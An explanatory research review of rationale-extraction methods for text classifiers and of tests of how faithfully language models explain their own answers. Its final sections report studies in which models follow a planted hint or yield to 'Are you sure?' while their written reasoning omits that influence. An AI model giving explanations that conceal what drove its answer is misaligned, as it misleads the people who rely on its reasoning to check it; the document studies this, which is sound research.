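Yuan and colleagues computed this total on hotel reviews for BERT and two related encoders, ELECTRA and RoBERTa, each in a base and a large version. In all six models, the total was much smaller at the final layer than at the other layers. They also plotted BERT's attention weights, which set how much each word draws on every other word. The weights differed clearly between words in the early layers but were nearly the same by the last layer.

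The measurement supports the idea but does not prove it, because the total depends on the size of the vectors as well as on how distinct they are. Dividing every vector by 10 would divide the total by 100, but a selector could undo this by multiplying its own weights by 10. The comparison also includes only transformers, so it does not show that GRU vectors are more distinct.

A better test is whether selection improves when the selector reads an earlier layer. Yuan and colleagues divided BERT's 12 layers between a selector and a predictor, trying every split that gave the selector between 1 and 11 layers. F1, averaged over five seeds, was highest when the selector had seven. They attribute the lower scores of larger selectors to homogeneity, and those of smaller selectors to a predictor powerful enough to overfit bad rationales. But each split changes both networks. A selector with 11 layers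 leaves the predictor only one, which could also explain the worse result.

### Splitting one BERT into two networks

The split is the basis of Yuan and colleagues' method, PLMR (Pre-trained Language Model's Rationalization). In the main version, the selector has seven layers and the predictor five. A text passes through the model as follows:

1. Five ordinary layers compute a vector for each word.
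2. A sixth layer updates the vectors, and a small added network decides which words to keep. The vectors of the other words become zero.
3. A seventh layer does the same with the words that remain. Its choice is the rationale.
4. The last five layers predict the label from the rationale.

The target share of words to keep falls in equal steps. With two pruning steps and a final target of 10 percent, for example, the model would keep 55 percent of the words at the first step and 10 percent at the second. Early pruning is meant to keep information from irrelevant words out of the vectors of relevant ones.

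During training, the predictor also reads the vectors for the full text. The loss has four parts:

total = rationale loss + full-text loss + λ × h(rationale loss − full-text loss) + length and fragmentation penalty

The function *h* rises with its input, so the third part rewards rationales that predict the label at least as well as the full text does. Yuan and colleagues set λ to 1 and suggest h(x) = x as one option. The full-text loss then cancels out, leaving the penalty plus twice the rationale loss. Their other suggestion, an exponential function, avoids this cancellation.

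The table compares F1 for BERT-based methods on the short reviews, with about 10 percent of the words selected.

| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 25.2 | 32.0 | 29.7 |
| FR | 31.8 | 39.5 | 33.7 |
| Causal rationalization | 39.0 | 49.1 | 38.1 |
| PLMR without the two full-text parts | 55.0 | 59.5 | 47.1 |
| PLMR | 56.8 | 64.0 | 50.2 |

Most of PLMR's advantage remains without the full-text parts of the loss, so it must come mainly from the split, the pruning or the training settings. Yuan and colleagues found that two pruning layers worked much better than one in the base version of BERT, and that the large version needed three, which supports pruning as a source of the advantage. The training settings are harder to rule out. Yuan and colleagues copied the first three rows from Zhang and colleagues, who trained for 10 epochs (passes through the data), while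 PLMR trained for 30 with a learning rate of 0.000005 for its BERT layers. FR's sensitivity to the learning rate suggests that the older methods might also have improved with new settings. Differences in how F1 was calculated account for another 2 to 5 points.

PLMR also did well against methods that use GRUs on longer reviews. At a selection rate of about 20 percent, its F1 scores were 89.0 on appearance, 81.9 on aroma and 55.8 on palate. MCD, the strongest GRU method on average, scored 82.3, 72.8 and 50.5. BERT can therefore support good selection, at least as measured by agreement with annotators. Larger encoders made little difference to the selections. On appearance, replacing BERT-base with BERT-large raised accuracy from 86.3 to 92.1 percent but lowered F1 from 89.0 to 88.3. The large versions of ELECTRA and RoBERTa gained 0.2 and 1.5 points of F1.

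The method's main drawback is that it ties the selector to the inner layers of a particular encoder, and each network gets only part of that encoder. It may also weaken the guarantee of exclusion. In the paper's equations, the predictor receives the masked input words, which would preserve the guarantee. But BERT's later layers normally take vectors from the earlier ones as input. If an implementation passes on the selected words' vectors from the seventh layer, those vectors already contain information from unselected words, which the reader never sees.

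### Keeping two encoders and changing the objective

Other repairs keep the guarantee and leave BERT whole, but change what the networks learn from.

Causal rationalization scores a selected word by removing it and running the predictor again. If the probability of the correct label is 0.90 with "clear" in the rationale and 0.70 without it, "clear" scores 0.20. A word whose removal changes nothing scores zero. Training rewards high scores, which discourages filler. But when "beautiful" and "clear" are each enough for the prediction, removing either one changes little, so both score close to zero. A full stop that has become a code for "positive" would score well. The method also needs an extra predictor run for each word it tests, and Zhang and colleagues name this added computation on long texts as its main limitation. To reduce it, they test only a random sample of the selected words, equal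 to 5 percent of the text's length.

A2I, which trains the predictor against an attacker, also helps with BERT. When Liu and colleagues added it to FR, F1 rose from 26.4 to 33.6 on appearance, from 34.8 to 40.5 on aroma and from 30.9 to 33.3 on palate. These scores come from single runs without the fragmentation penalty, and the three improved scores are still far below FR's results with GRUs.

N2R trains the selector to find words that produce a long vector in the predictor's encoder. With BERT, it reached an F1 of 49.9 on appearance and 57.6 on aroma in *Breaking Free from MMI*. The appearance score is about twice the RNP score that the paper takes from Zhang and colleagues. With GRUs, N2R scored 72.7 on appearance and 68.7 on aroma at a selection rate of about 15 percent, so BERT still seems to do worse, although the settings may not match. N2R has no direct link between the selector and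 the label, so it relies on the predictor having learned the right words.

### Training the networks separately

FRESH, the method of Jain and colleagues, avoids joint training. It uses the first classifier's word scores to fix the rationales before training the second classifier, so the two cannot jointly learn a code, and interlocking cannot occur.

However, the selection never improves in response to the predictor's mistakes. If the scores miss an important phrase, the second classifier must predict without it. Someone also has to choose the attribution method and the share of words to keep. The scores measure how much each word influenced the first classifier, which does not make the final prediction.

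*UNIREX*, by Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), takes the opposite approach and trains the classifier and a rationale extractor together. The training rewards accurate labels, rationales that are sufficient and comprehensive for the classifier, and agreement with human rationales where these are available. The extractor learns directly from the human rationales which words to choose, so it depends less on the weak signal from the label. But annotations cost money, and training on them makes agreement with annotators a poor independent test. The classifier also reads the full text, so words outside the rationale can affect its prediction.

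### Letting the classifier read everything

Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, give up the guarantee too, but they need no human rationales to train the model. A single transformer reads the full text and produces a label along with a mask for each possible label. The mask values lie between 0 and 1. Training then checks the mask for the correct label in three steps:

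1. The program makes a version of the text that keeps the highlighted words and blends the others towards blank padding.
2. It makes a second version that does the reverse.
3. The same model classifies both. The loss is low if the first version leads to the correct label and the second gives that label a low probability.

The model learns to classify only from the original texts, and the two altered versions train only the masks. This prevents a code from developing in the usual way, because the classifier never learns that a highlighted full stop means "positive".

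Brinner and Zarrieß also make the masks smooth without a fragmentation penalty. Each word has a weight and a width, and adds part of its weight to its neighbours. With a width of 3, the value training pushes widths towards, a word with a weight of 4 adds about 2.9 to the word next to it, 1.1 to the second word away and 0.2 to the third. The model then turns each word's total into a mask value. High-scoring words therefore tend to come in runs, as selected words do in human rationales.

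The table shows results on film reviews, with BERT in every model. Agreement is the area under the precision-recall curve, and the scores on the two removal tests are averages over 19 selection rates. The two-player model is the paper's BERT version of RNP, and the three-player model adds a complement predictor.

| Method | F1 for labels | Agreement | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
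|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player model | 0.930 | 0.516 | −0.024 | 0.210 |
| Three-player model | 0.955 | 0.458 | 0.003 | 0.354 |
| A2R | 0.955 | 0.474 | 0.109 | 0.320 |
| Self-training | 0.975 | 0.567 | −0.029 | 0.851 |

An ordinary BERT classifier scored 0.965 on the labels, so self-training did not reduce accuracy. On a harder dataset of scientific abstracts with ten labels, self-training scored 0.445 for agreement, compared with 0.272 for the two-player model and 0.220 for random scores. Self-training had worse sufficiency on this dataset, at 0.088 against −0.052.

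The comprehensiveness results make self-training look better than it is, because its loss rewards almost exactly what the removal tests measure. The two-player predictor was also at a disadvantage because it trained only on short rationales and had to classify much longer texts in the test. The agreement scores depend partly on human annotations, since Brinner and Zarrieß chose which version of each trained model to keep by measuring its agreement with annotators on validation texts.

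The method takes longer to train because each step needs extra runs of the model and learning the masks takes longer than learning the labels. Brinner and Zarrieß also acknowledge that word scores cannot fully describe the model's reasoning.

### Signs that a run has failed

A run that selects poor rationales is hard to detect from its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained four BERT-based methods on medical claims to identify patients with geographic atrophy, an eye disease. The methods' areas under the curve, a standard measure of prediction, ranged only from 83.3 to 84.3. For one patient, causal rationalization highlighted defects in the field of vision, an irregular heartbeat and diabetes, which Zhang and colleagues describe as risk factors. RNP also highlighted the last two, but most of its selections concerned problems such as hip, shoulder and back pain. These records had no human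 rationales, so F1 could not be used to measure the difference.

Several checks need no human rationales:

- Look at how much of each text the model selects. Brinner and Zarrieß found that a stronger smoothness penalty quickly led to models that selected every word or none. An average of 10 percent can hide a mixture of empty and overlong rationales.
- Compare the share of punctuation and function words in the rationales with their share in the full texts. A fixed threshold can condemn good rationales, as the Pilsner example shows.
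- Check whether the selections depend on position, a failure that *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) describes. Beer reviews often begin with appearance, so a preference for the opening can be legitimate. If someone moves that sentence to the end and the model still selects the opening, something is wrong.
- Give the rationales to a separate classifier trained on full texts. If the model's own predictor is right 85 percent of the time and the other classifier is close to guessing, the two networks may be using a code. Some loss is normal on such fragments.
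- Train another predictor on random selections of the same length. If its accuracy on new texts is close to the model's, the selector has contributed little.
- Train a new attacker against the finished predictor. If it succeeds much more than half of the time, read the words it picks to see whether they are punctuation or real praise and criticism.
- Plant a meaningless mark that goes with the label in the training texts, as Zhang and colleagues did, and count how often the selector picks it.
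- Repeat the training with several seeds and learning rates. If the rationales change greatly while accuracy stays the same, no single run is a reliable guide to which words matter.

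## Do trained selectors or language models come closer to human rationales?

Trained selectors and language models match human rationales about equally well on the beer and hotel reviews. Neither is closer on every dataset, and one of the largest gaps in the published scores may exist only because one method selected more text than the other. The direct evidence is also limited to a single set of experiments with Llama-3.1-8b-instruct, run by the group that designed the selective methods in the comparison, A2I and N2R. A2I trains the predictor against an attacker, and N2R has the selector look for words that produce a long vector.

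### One set of Llama results in two papers

Liu and colleagues report the comparison in an appendix to *Breaking Free from MMI* and again, with two more datasets, in an appendix to *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*. Llama's scores on the four shared datasets are identical in both papers, so neither paper independently confirms the other.

The two-shot version of Llama saw human rationales for two reviews in its prompt, while the fine-tuned version trained on labels alone. For the fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a network's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them:

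new weights = W + B × A

Suppose *W* is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, about 16.8 million. If *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, their product is the same size as *W*, but training adjusts only 65,536 numbers. (Researchers can choose a larger or smaller value than 8.) Reductions like this make it practical to fine-tune a model with 8 billion parameters on four consumer graphics cards, as Liu and colleagues did.

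The selective models are far smaller, with GRU encoders that represent each word in context by 200 numbers. But they need a lot of labelled text, with training sets ranging from 14,472 reviews for hotel location to 150,098 for hotel cleanliness.

The table gives precision, recall and F1, in that order. The A2I scores are for standard RNP with A2I added, which selected about 10 percent of the words. N2R selected about 15 percent.

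| Dataset | Llama, two-shot | Llama, fine-tuned | RNP with A2I | N2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 15.4 / 16.0 / 15.7 | 86.3 / 46.2 / 60.2 | 78.3 / 45.8 / 57.8 | 81.9 / 65.3 / 72.7 |
| Beer, aroma | 17.9 / 24.2 / 20.6 | 73.2 / 50.6 / 59.8 | 86.0 / 54.3 / 66.6 | 70.2 / 67.2 / 68.7 |
| Beer, palate | 13.0 / 22.2 / 16.4 | 61.7 / 42.6 / 50.4 | 66.3 / 58.2 / 62.0 | – |
| Hotel, location | 45.8 / 59.1 / 51.6 | 58.6 / 39.0 / 46.8 | 50.2 / 53.4 / 51.7 | – |
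| Hotel, service | 45.3 / 51.7 / 48.3 | 77.3 / 40.6 / 53.3 | 46.8 / 47.4 / 47.1 | 42.8 / 56.3 / 48.6 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 39.3 / 43.0 / 41.1 | 54.9 / 31.3 / 39.9 | 34.7 / 38.2 / 36.4 | 31.8 / 53.4 / 39.8 |

Given two examples and no training on the task, Llama does very badly on the beer reviews but surprisingly well on the hotel reviews. There it equals RNP with A2I on location and beats it by 1.2 points on service and 4.7 on cleanliness. FR with A2I, the stronger version, has a higher F1 than Llama on location, at 57.3.

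Fine-tuning greatly improves the beer results but helps on only one of the three hotel datasets. The fine-tuned model has the highest precision in the table on beer appearance and on all three hotel datasets, but its recall is mostly low. N2R is 12.5 points ahead of the fine-tuned model on appearance and 8.9 points ahead on aroma, level with it on cleanliness, and 4.7 points behind on service.

### Praise for the wrong part of the beer

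Two-shot Llama's beer scores are about what random selection would produce. The precision of randomly chosen words, meaning the share of them that annotators also marked, should be close to the share of the whole text that annotators marked, which is 18.5 percent for appearance, 15.6 for aroma and 12.4 for palate. Llama's precision was 15.4, 17.9 and 13.0 percent respectively, slightly worse than chance on appearance.

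A model can fall below chance by consistently quoting the wrong passage. Liu and colleagues print an example, the review of the opaque orange beer with a creamy head. Llama supported its correct label by quoting praise for the balance of styles, the bitter, dry finish and the carbonation, and the drinker's overall verdict. The annotator had marked only the description of the colour and the head, so the quotation has a precision and recall of zero. Llama seems to have explained why the drinker liked the beer in general, although the question was only about its appearance.

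This answer was also in the wrong format, but few answers were, so formatting cannot explain most of the low scores. Many correctly formatted answers must also have quoted the wrong words.

Hotel reviews may be easier because guests tend to name the thing they are judging. One review in *Breaking Free from MMI* praises a "great hotel with excellent location" and calls the service "wonderful", so a model asked about location can look for the word "location". Beer reviewers rarely write "appearance" and instead mention a thin head or a murky colour, which the model has to recognise as comments on how the beer looks. Liu and colleagues do not test this explanation, and Llama can surely recognise "crisp yellow" as a description of colour. The appendices also report only one two-shot set-up, and a clearer instruction might have done much better, so the beer scores are poor evidence of what a prompted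 language model can do.

### How labels alone could teach a model where to look

Training on labels improves the quotations even though the model never sees a correct one, probably because of the version of the beer data used here. Lei and colleagues had removed many of the reviews in which ratings for different aspects rise and fall together, so a drinker's general enthusiasm is a weak guide to the appearance label. To predict the label, the model has to rely on the comments about appearance, and it may then also quote those comments as its reasons.

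If so, fine-tuned Llama and RNP learn which passages matter from the same kind of information. RNP's selector also starts with no link between "thin head" and appearance, and learns one only because the words help the predictor. Llama has the advantage of having already learned what the words mean.

On the hotel reviews, fine-tuning mainly made the quotations shorter and more accurate. Precision on service rose from 45.3 to 77.3, while recall fell from 51.7 to 40.6. Precision also rose and recall fell on the other two hotel datasets, where the net effect was a lower F1. A reader who wants a short and reliable quotation would probably prefer the fine-tuned model on all three datasets, even where its F1 is lower.

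### Allowing for length

Liu and colleagues did not control how much text Llama quoted, and they list its selection rate as not available. It is possible to estimate the rate from the published scores. Precision and recall both start from the same overlap, so dividing recall by precision leaves the ratio of selected words to marked words:

share selected = (recall ÷ precision) × share in the human rationale

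For fine-tuned Llama on beer appearance, this gives 46.2 ÷ 86.3 × 18.5 percent, or 9.9 percent of the text. The Llama columns in the next table are this report's estimates, calculated the same way, not figures from Liu and colleagues. The formula is exact only if precision and recall are calculated over the pooled words of all reviews. They appear to be, because the formula reproduces the selective methods' published rates to within 0.2 points.

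| Dataset | Human rationale | Llama, two-shot (estimate) | Llama, fine-tuned (estimate) | RNP with A2I | N2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 18.5% | 19.2% | 9.9% | 10.8% | 14.8% |
| Beer, aroma | 15.6% | 21.1% | 10.8% | 9.8% | 14.9% |
| Beer, palate | 12.4% | 21.2% | 8.6% | 10.9% | – |
| Hotel, location | 8.5% | 11.0% | 5.7% | 9.0% | – |
| Hotel, service | 11.5% | 13.1% | 6.0% | 11.6% | 15.1% |
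| Hotel, cleanliness | 8.9% | 9.7% | 5.1% | 9.7% | 14.8% |

By these estimates, fine-tuned Llama quoted too little text to beat N2R on beer appearance. It quoted 9.9 percent of the text, while the human rationale takes up 18.5 percent. Even if every quoted word had been in the rationale, giving a precision of 100, its recall would have been only 53.5 percent and its F1 69.7, below N2R's 72.7. N2R's lead therefore does not show that it chooses better words.

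RNP with A2I is a fairer comparison on the beer reviews because its selections are about as long as Llama's. Llama's F1 is slightly higher on appearance, at 60.2 against 57.8, although RNP with A2I selects slightly more text. The selector has higher precision and recall on the other two aspects, with an F1 of 66.6 against 59.8 on aroma and 62.0 against 50.4 on palate.

The gap on appearance is small enough to be due to chance. When Liu and colleagues trained A2I with five seeds at a selection rate of about 15 percent, its F1 on appearance had a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Llama's scores have no reported measure of variation. The gaps on aroma and palate are harder to attribute to chance, though the A2I scores in this comparison come from one seed.

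*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* also compares Llama with selectors that pick 20 or 30 percent of the text. At 20 percent, FR with A2I scores 82.7 on appearance, against Llama's 60.2, but it selects twice as much text. That score still matters to someone who wants the whole human rationale, but it does not show how Llama would have scored if Liu and colleagues had asked it for longer quotations.

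The hotel comparison is less even. On service, fine-tuned Llama quotes about half as much as RNP with A2I and still has the higher F1. If Llama quoted as much as the selector, only about 14 percent of the extra words would have to be in the human rationale for their F1 scores to tie. On cleanliness, the figure is 13 percent. Both figures seem easy to reach, since the rest of a phrase that humans marked often lies right beside the quoted words. On location, where the selector has the higher F1, the figure is 37 percent, and it is hard to guess whether the extra words would reach it.

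The closest match in the amount of text selected is on cleanliness, where two-shot Llama and RNP with A2I both select an estimated or reported 9.7 percent. Llama scores 41.1 and RNP with A2I scores 36.4. N2R scores 39.8 on the same dataset, but this may understate how well it chooses words, because it selects 14.8 percent of the text and annotators marked only 8.9 percent.

Human rationales helped to set the length of the models' rationales in most of these cases. Researchers chose the selectors' target shares with the human share in mind, and the two examples in Llama's prompt showed how long a rationale should be and what it should look like. Fine-tuned Llama was trained only on labels and had no such guidance, which may be one reason its quotations are so short.

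### Quotations without a prediction

In 53.0 percent of its answers on hotel cleanliness, the fine-tuned model did not classify the review as positive or negative. Liu and colleagues also report 50.5 percent, but attribute it to the location data in one passage and the service data in another. They do not report Llama's accuracy because, they say, counting these answers as errors would make it misleadingly low.

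That worry is reasonable, but the papers could have reported the accuracy of the answers that did name a class and the share that did not. Without those figures, readers cannot tell from these papers whether Llama's better quotations came with better or worse predictions. RNP with A2I labelled at least 96.5 percent of the reviews correctly on each hotel dataset.

The missing labels also affect what the agreement scores mean. When Llama quotes a sentence about clean rooms but gives no label, it has found the relevant passage without explaining a decision. Strangely, a model trained only on labels often fails to produce one. The training and test prompts may have differed, or the model may have stopped following the required format. Either would make it harder to know what fine-tuning contributed to the quotations.

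The scores also depend on how Liu and colleagues matched the quotations to the review. A selector marks positions in a text, so counting the overlap is simple. A language model writes out words, which then have to be located in the review. If Llama quotes "a good beer" and the review uses "a" and "beer" several times, the quotation has to be matched to the right ones. The appendices do not describe this step. Errors in it would be most likely to lower the scores of answers that paraphrase or change the punctuation.

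The researchers who ran the comparison had designed the selective methods and knew how to tune those methods. They adjusted the training settings for RNP and reused them for its variants. A language model specialist might have put similar effort into Llama's prompt.

Llama-3.1-8b was also the smallest model in a family that Meta released in July 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since. A limited search found no later comparison between trained selectors and a stronger language model, though newer papers make other comparisons. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks and found that their explanations largely matched human judgement, but that a gap remained between the models' apparent and actual reasoning. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares the reasons that question-answering models write with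 attribution scores put into words, testing how well each helps someone predict what the model will do.

### What each method needs

The choice between a selector and a language model also depends on the available data. For a new aspect of hotel reviews, such as breakfast, a selector would need thousands of labelled reviews before it could mark anything, while a language model could start with two examples. The hotel results suggest that the language model's quotations might match annotators' choices about as well as the selector's do, but the beer results show that they can also match very poorly, so it is worth annotating a small test set to check.

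Liu and colleagues argue that small models are good enough for simple classification and cost less to train and tune for a single dataset. They also suggest using a selector to cut each text down to its rationale, then training a language model on the shortened texts. This would save memory and might keep the language model from learning biases in the discarded text. They do not test the idea, and the selector's mistakes would pass into the training data.

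A selector also guarantees that the predictor never sees the words left out of the rationale. Llama reads the whole review before labeling it, so even when its quotation matches the annotator's rationale exactly, other words in the review may have affected the label.

### Zero-shot explanations of film reviews and news articles

Two-shot Llama saw two human rationales before it gave its own. In *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) gave models only instructions and a text, with no example rationales. They did not include a trained selector, so their results cannot show which approach comes closer to human rationales. The results do show how well a prompted model agrees with annotators on other kinds of text.

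Brandl and Eberle tested four models: Llama-2-13B, Mistral-7B, a compressed version of Mixtral-8x7B, and the same Llama-3.1-8B that Liu and colleagues used. The easier texts were two sets of about 250 sentences from film reviews, averaging 15 to 18 tokens. One set was also translated into Danish and Italian. The harder texts were English news articles in which annotators had marked evidence of forced labour using the International Labour Organization's indicators. They used the four most common indicators and asked a yes-or-no question about each, with its definition in the prompt. A later version of the study, *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024), adds a third task, checking claims.

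Each test had three steps:

1. The model classified the text.
2. If the answer was correct, the model had to list the words that supported it. For the news articles, this step applied only when the indicator was present.
3. Brandl and Eberle compared these words with the human rationale and with the words that an attribution method ranked highest.

The attribution method was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts from the model's score for the class the model predicted and passes that score back through the network one layer at a time. At each layer, it divides the score among the layer's inputs, until every input word has a share. Brandl and Eberle kept as many top-ranked words as the annotators had marked.

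At first, the models listed about 80 percent of the words in a film sentence, while people had marked about 30 percent. Brandl and Eberle therefore gave the models a maximum number of words for each sentence, based on the length of its human rationale. The models sometimes exceeded this limit, but their selections became about as long as the human ones. This method is zero-shot in that the prompt contains no examples, but it provides more information about length than RNP receives, because RNP has only one target share for a whole dataset.

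### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Selecting most of a short sentence can produce a respectable F1 by accident. If annotators marked 30 percent of the words, a random 80 percent would score about 44. Brandl and Eberle therefore use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two sets of marks would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

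In an invented sentence of 20 words, the annotator and the model each mark six words, four of which are the same. They agree on these four and on the 12 words that neither marked, so observed agreement is 16 ÷ 20, or 0.80. By chance, both would mark a given word with probability 0.3 × 0.3 and both would leave it out with probability 0.7 × 0.7, so chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or 0.52, while F1 for the same selection is 0.67.

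The table gives the range across the four models.

| Texts | Accuracy | Kappa between self-explanations and annotators |
|---|---|---|
| English film sentences | 0.85–1.00 | 0.53–0.60 (Mixtral 0.32–0.35) |
| Forced labour, indicator 1 | 0.39–0.65 | 0.06–0.16 |
| Forced labour, indicator 2 | 0.48–0.58 | 0.15–0.27 |
| Forced labour, indicator 5 | 0.81–0.92 | 0.15–0.37 |
| Forced labour, indicator 8 | 0.90 | 0.24–0.44 |

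On the film sentences, most of the models agreed with the annotators about as well as in the worked example. Llama-3.1's kappa stayed above 0.5 in all three languages, including Danish, which none of the models officially supports. The words LRP selected hardly matched the annotators' choices, with a kappa near zero in most cases.

For every model except Mixtral, the self-explanations also agreed with the annotators better than groups of annotators from different backgrounds had agreed with one another in an earlier study, where F1 was between 0.5 and 0.6. In the film set from that study, however, Brandl and Eberle compared the model with the average choice of about eight annotators. Averaging removes individual quirks and probably makes the choice easier to match, so the higher agreement does not mean that the models understand the sentences better than people do.

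The same model, Llama, gave very different results on the beer reviews with two-shot prompting. A film sentence usually has one subject, so any praise in it is a good reason for a positive label. In a beer review, the model also has to leave out praise for other aspects. The film data are also well known, and Brandl and Eberle assume that most models saw the English sentences in training.

Agreement was much lower on the news articles, which are longer and require more than spotting praise. The models also classified the articles poorly. Each indicator applies to between 117 and 256 of the 989 articles, so if the accuracy figures cover all of them, always answering "no" would be right at least 74 percent of the time. On the first two indicators, every model did worse than that, presumably by answering "yes" too often. Some of the correct "yes" answers may therefore have been right by chance,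 and a model that had not identified the evidence would be unlikely to quote it.

### A person can find the words that matter to the model

Brandl and Eberle also tested faithfulness by masking the chosen words and measuring how far the probability of the correct answer fell, a test much like comprehensiveness. They applied it to the self-explanations, the words selected with LRP and the human rationales, with randomly selected words as a baseline.

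The self-explanations did better than LRP for some models and tasks and worse for others. Brandl and Eberle conclude that self-explanations are good explanations for text classification, because they agree with people much more closely than LRP does and are about as faithful.

The human rationales complicate this conclusion. Annotators who had never seen the models marked the words that justified the label to a person, and masking those words lowered the model's confidence about as much as masking the words the model had named. A self-explanation can therefore pass this faithfulness test by listing the words a sensible reader would pick, without drawing on any knowledge of how the model reached its answer. In film sentences, those words are likely to matter to almost any competent classifier.

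LRP may also be a weak standard here. Brandl and Eberle found that the words it ranked highest were typically in the instructions, such as the question or the class definition, rather than in the text to be classified. This could accurately reflect what drove the answer, but annotators marked only the text, so an attribution method that points to the instructions will disagree with them. A contrastive version, which explains why the model chose one class over another, did not change the results much.

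The tests also left out every text that a model misclassified. When a model wrongly calls a film review positive, the words that support the correct label are likely to differ from the words that misled the model, and an explanation has to give one or the other. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's rule, these wrong predictions need explaining as much as correct ones. Leaving them out makes it easier for an explanation to match the annotator's rationale and also pass the masking test.

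## How faithfully do large language models explain their own answers?

A language model reads the whole text before classifying it, and nothing in its design makes the answer depend on the words it later cites. If Llama rates the Pilsner's appearance as positive and quotes "crisp yellow", the label may still have come from other words or from a general tendency to rate beers positively. An experiment is needed to tell whether the quoted words affected the label.

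Researchers mainly use four tests, each of which compares what the model writes with what it does. They remove the words the model cited, or make an edit that the model said would change its answer, and see whether the answer changes. They also plant a hint and see whether the explanation mentions it, or check whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model's other answers.

### Removing the cited words

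Madsen and colleagues run the first test entirely through ordinary chat requests:

1. They ask the model to classify a text as positive, negative, neutral or unknown.
2. They ask it to list the words without which nobody could determine the sentiment.
3. They replace those words in the text with the marker "REDACTED".
4. They open a new conversation and ask for the classification again. The explanation passes if the model can no longer classify the text.

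A failure does not prove that the citation was false, because the remaining words may support the same label.

Madsen and colleagues tested five models from the Llama2, Falcon and Mistral families, which are old by now. The largest Llama2, with 70 billion parameters, was faithful by this test on only two of four tasks: judging whether one text follows from another, and answering artificial questions in which only two words matter, a person and a place. On film reviews, Mistral was by far the best model, though it is a tenth of that size. Rewording the prompts made little difference to Llama2's results, so phrasing probably doesn't explain the variation between tasks.

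Passing the test is also weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations*, point out that the test sets no limit on the number of words. A model that listed every word in the review would always pass. The gaps left by redaction may also prompt the model to answer "unknown", which the instructions allow. Redacting the same number of random words would show how often that happens. Brandl and Eberle found with a similar masking test that words chosen by annotators who had never seen the model can do about as well as the model's own.

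### Asking for an edit that changes the answer

In an example from Madsen and colleagues, Llama2 rejected a candidate for a senior software job. They asked it to change five words or fewer in the résumé so that its answer would be yes, and the model replaced a biology degree with a computer science degree. It then read the edited résumé in a new conversation and said yes. The new conversation is necessary because in the old one the model might say yes only because the user had just asked for that answer.

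The model had found a change that mattered to its decision, but the biology degree was not necessarily the reason for the first answer, since other edits might have worked too. In a beer review, replacing "beautiful" with "murky" removes praise and adds a complaint. If the label changes, "murky" may be the only cause, and "beautiful" may not have influenced the original label.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, gave this test to ten models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, ranging from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. The models classified film reviews and judged how pairs of sentences relate. The main measure was the flip rate:

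flip rate = texts whose label changes after the model's edit ÷ all texts

Flip rates rose sharply with model size (correlation 0.87), by about 12 percentage points per doubling. That trend has to level off, because growing from 1 to 70 billion parameters takes about six doublings, which already add more than 70 points, and a rate can't exceed 100%.

Kalyvas and colleagues also measured the share of edits that fell on words in the human rationale. In the toy beer review, the annotator marked "beautiful clear dark gold color". If a model changed "beautiful", "clear" and "poured", two of its three edits would be in the rationale, for a score of 0.67. This score also rose with model size (correlation 0.78). Larger models had higher flip rates without rewriting more of the text, and if anything their edits stayed slightly closer to the original.

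One version of the prompt asked the model to first name the key words behind its prediction and then edit those words. Its edits became smaller and fell more often on the human rationale, but they changed the label less often. These explanations would have looked better to a reader, even though they were less faithful. A version that kept the classification and the request for an edit in one conversation changed the label most often in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

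Even a high flip rate doesn't show that a model's edits draw on knowledge of how it works. Madsen and colleagues note that a model could pass by imitating people well, both when it classifies and when it edits. Larger models are better imitators, which could explain much of the trend. Having a different model write the edits would help to distinguish imitation from self-knowledge. If those edits flipped the first model's predictions just as often, the test would be measuring knowledge of language rather than self-knowledge.

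### Planting a hint

The third test creates a known influence on the answer. Turpin and colleagues introduced it in 2023, when models such as GPT-3.5 followed hints in the prompt and then justified their answers without mentioning them. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, applied it to reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. They used multiple-choice exam questions, and each test went as follows:

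1. The model answers a question, such as which culture people once called the temple-mound builders. It correctly chooses "Mississippian".
2. It answers again, but the prompt now adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is "Hohokam".
3. If the model switches to "Hohokam", a second language model reads its reasoning. The reasoning passes only if it says that the professor's opinion affected the answer. Repeating the opinion is not enough.

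One reply that passed, from a Qwen model, included the reasoning that "Mississippian" seemed the best fit but that the model should respect the professor's choice. A reply that failed simply stated that the Hohokam were the mound builders.

The table shows how often the reasoning passed when the model had switched to the hinted answer.

| Hint | Qwen | Gemini | DeepSeek-R1 | Best non-reasoning model |
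|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| Black square beside an option | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| Long argument for an option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| Answer inserted as if the model had given it | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

Reasoning models did much better on the first three hints, but all the models did badly when the hint looked like their own earlier answer. Their explanations also rarely mentioned that they had changed an answer because the user asked, "Are you sure?"

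Some explanations counted as failures for not mentioning a hint may have had no influence to report, because the model switched to the hinted answer by chance. The hints changed about 10 to 30 percent of the reasoning models' answers, but answers also changed about 1 to 5 percent of the time for unrelated reasons, such as randomness.

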